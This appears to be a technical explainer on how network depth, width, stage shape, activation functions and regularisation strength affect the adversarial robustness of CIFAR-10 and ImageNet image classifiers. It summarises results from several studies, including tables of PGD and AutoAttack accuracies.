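The same experiments show that an architecture comparison can mislead if the attack is too short. One 101-layer network, trained with a ten-step attack and an extra loss term that penalizes differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, kept 50.2% accuracy under ten attack steps but only 0.8% under 2,000. Adversarial examples existed for most of the images it classified correctly under the shorter attack, but ten steps were too few to find them.

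### Where to put the layers

Adding capacity everywhere isn't always best. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth of a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. This network has three stages of residual blocks. The image representation shrinks in height and width from one stage to the next but gains channels, the separate feature maps that each layer computes.

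One study trained networks with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages and tested them with 20 steps of PGD. The most robust network had 9 blocks in the first stage, 7 in the second and 1 in the last. It had 22 million weights, half as many as the standard network with 5 blocks in each stage, which ranked 45th. Some networks with over 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million.

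Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage increased it. Narrowing the stages had similar effects. Cutting the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 gave about 55% robust accuracy with 17 million weights. But the last stage is necessary, because removing it altogether lowered robust accuracy by 2 points compared with the standard network.

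The last stage also has most of the weights. At the standard width, a typical 3×3 convolution there connects 640 channels to 640 and has 3.7 million weights, while one in the first stage connects 160 to 160 and has 0.23 million. Removing one block from the last stage therefore reduces the parameter count as much as removing 16 from the first, but it reduces the depth by only one block.

Huang and colleagues compared a standard network of 66 million weights with a reshaped network of 68 million, with width factors of 20, 20 and 8, to separate the effect of shape from that of size. The table shows robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and RST adds 500,000 training images.

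| Training method | PGD, standard | PGD, reshaped | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.1% | 55.4% | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| TRADES | 56.0% | 57.7% | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| MART | 58.0% | 59.1% | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| RST | 65.6% | 66.5% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

The reshaped network is more robust in every comparison, and total capacity can't explain this because the two networks are almost the same size. But with ordinary adversarial training, its apparent advantage falls from 2.3 points under PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

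Huang and colleagues explain the result through the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. They estimated it from the output changes that PGD could cause. Narrowing the first stage reduced the estimate for that stage but not for the whole network, because later layers compensated. Narrowing the last stage reduced the estimate for the whole network. They suggest this is because the last stage is closest to the output.

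This can't be the full explanation, since narrowing the second stage also lowered the whole network's estimated Lipschitz constant without making the network more robust. Early layers apparently need enough capacity to extract features that survive an attack, and a smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't make up for losing those features.

### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

An image counts toward robust accuracy if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, call the share of images that meet the second condition the perturbation stability. A classifier can have perfect stability and still be useless, for example if it gives every image the same label.

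They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with the objective

clean loss + λ × (increase in the loss under attack),

where λ sets the strength of the robustness term. TRADES replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move. The table shows its results under 20-step PGD, averaged over three runs.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ tried | Robust accuracy, best λ |
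|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

With λ fixed at 6, the widest network has no higher robust accuracy than the one half as wide, because it classifies slightly more clean images correctly but is less stable. A larger λ restores some of the stability and gives the widest network the highest robust accuracy. Earlier researchers often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which hid part of the benefit of width.

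The gain from width therefore comes mainly from more accurate classification, not from outputs that are harder to perturb. This suggests that width helps through capacity and generalisation. When Wu and colleagues trained networks with λ = 6, the wider network had a lower clean loss but a larger robustness term. That term should have been smaller if extra width mainly helped the trainer to minimise it.

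The choice of λ also complicates the results on network shape. Huang and colleagues ran their search with ordinary adversarial training, which corresponds to λ = 1. At that setting, Wu and colleagues found 50.9% robust accuracy for a width factor of 5 and 50.1% for 10. At λ = 2, the wider network did better, with 55.8% against 54.1%. Shrinking the last stage may therefore have helped partly because the large network had too little regularisation, and tuning λ for every shape might reduce the benefit.

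Tuning λ by trying six values on the widest network took 192 GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues instead tuned λ on a very thin network, recorded the ratio between its clean loss and its robustness term, and adjusted λ during the wide network's training to keep the same ratio. This took 50 GPU-hours and gave the same robust accuracy, 56.5%. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

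### Why theory gives conflicting answers

Several theorems suggest that larger networks should be less robust. Huang and colleagues bound the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random Gaussian weights by a product with one factor per layer. If every layer has h units and the weights have standard deviation s, each factor is 2s√h. The bound grows exponentially with depth if 2s√h exceeds 1, and it also grows with width if s is fixed.

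But practitioners normally reduce s as the width h grows. He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, uses s = √(2/h), which makes each factor about 2.8 for any width, so the bound no longer predicts harm from width. It still predicts harm from depth, but it multiplies worst cases that needn't occur together, and it describes weights before training.

Wu and colleagues measured input gradients in trained networks and found that they were generally larger in wider networks. They also derived an upper bound on the gradient that grows with the square root of the width, for very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values. The measurements are more direct evidence, because the bound can grow without the gradient itself growing.

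The starting weights can reverse the effect of depth. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies robustness averaged over perturbations rather than in the worst case. It proves that when the weights barely move during training, depth improves average robustness under LeCun initialisation but reduces it under He initialisation. It also finds that width reduces average robustness when a network has too few parameters for its data, and improves it when there are more than enough.

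A rough calculation suggests why initialisation matters so much. LeCun initialisation gives the weights a variance of 1/h, half that of He initialisation. In a random ReLU network, about half the units are off, so each layer roughly halves the squared length of the signal under LeCun initialisation and preserves it under He initialisation. After ten layers, the output and its response to a perturbation are both about 32 times smaller under LeCun initialisation.

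Shrinking every logit by the same factor leaves all predictions unchanged, so this effect alone wouldn't improve robust accuracy. A theorem about how much the output changes and an experimental result about error rates can therefore both be correct even when they seem to conflict. Unlike the theory, the experiments also involve residual connections, batch normalisation and weights that change a lot during adversarial training.

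### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons seemed to show that vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them with attention, were more robust than convolutional networks. In 2021, Yutong Bai and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by comparing a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a transformer of similar size, DeiT-S, under matched adversarial training at ε = 4/255.

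Under AutoAttack, the transformer, which used GELU, had about 35.5% robust accuracy, and the standard ResNet, which used ReLU, had about 26%. When Bai and colleagues switched the ResNet to GELU, it also reached about 35.5%. The activation function accounted for the whole difference, and attention gave no visible advantage.

That gain of about nine points is close to what Cihang Xie and colleagues found with SiLU on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 Yu and colleagues found a difference of only 0.3 points between GELU and ReLU. One possible reason is that adversarial training tends to underfit ImageNet and overfit CIFAR-10. However, smooth activations had lower training accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they don't always make fitting easier. Measuring robust accuracy on the ImageNet training images would help test whether underfitting explains the larger gain there.

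### Scaling and recent scores

With a small network and no extra images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is still not much above 50%. Yu and colleagues, for example, reported 54.8% in 2026. Larger models trained on far more data score much higher. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack with a very large Wide ResNet and images from generative models.

They also fitted scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount and quality of data, and computation. The fitted curves level off near 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked images was also about 90%, partly because some perturbations at this budget make the original label doubtful.

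In the same year, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. They trained a transformer with roughly a billion parameters on web-scale data. To keep the compute manageable, they did most of the training with small inputs and weak attacks, then finished with larger inputs and stronger attacks.

These scores can't show which architecture is best, because the models also differ in size, data and training method. The smaller controlled experiments suggest that data matters more than the network's shape. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, RST, which uses 500,000 extra images, scored 9 points higher than TRADES on the same standard network, while reshaping the network added less than 2 points with either method.

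Extra data may also make extra capacity more useful. Huang and colleagues enlarged their reshaped network from 17 to 68 million weights without extra data and gained only 0.4 points under PGD. Wu and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, and doubling the width of a 28-layer network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0% to 61.8%. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different training methods and attacks, but it fits the wide gaps between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10. A network that resists attacks on 82% of its training images but only 49% of its test images has more to gain from new images than from an easier optimisation problem.
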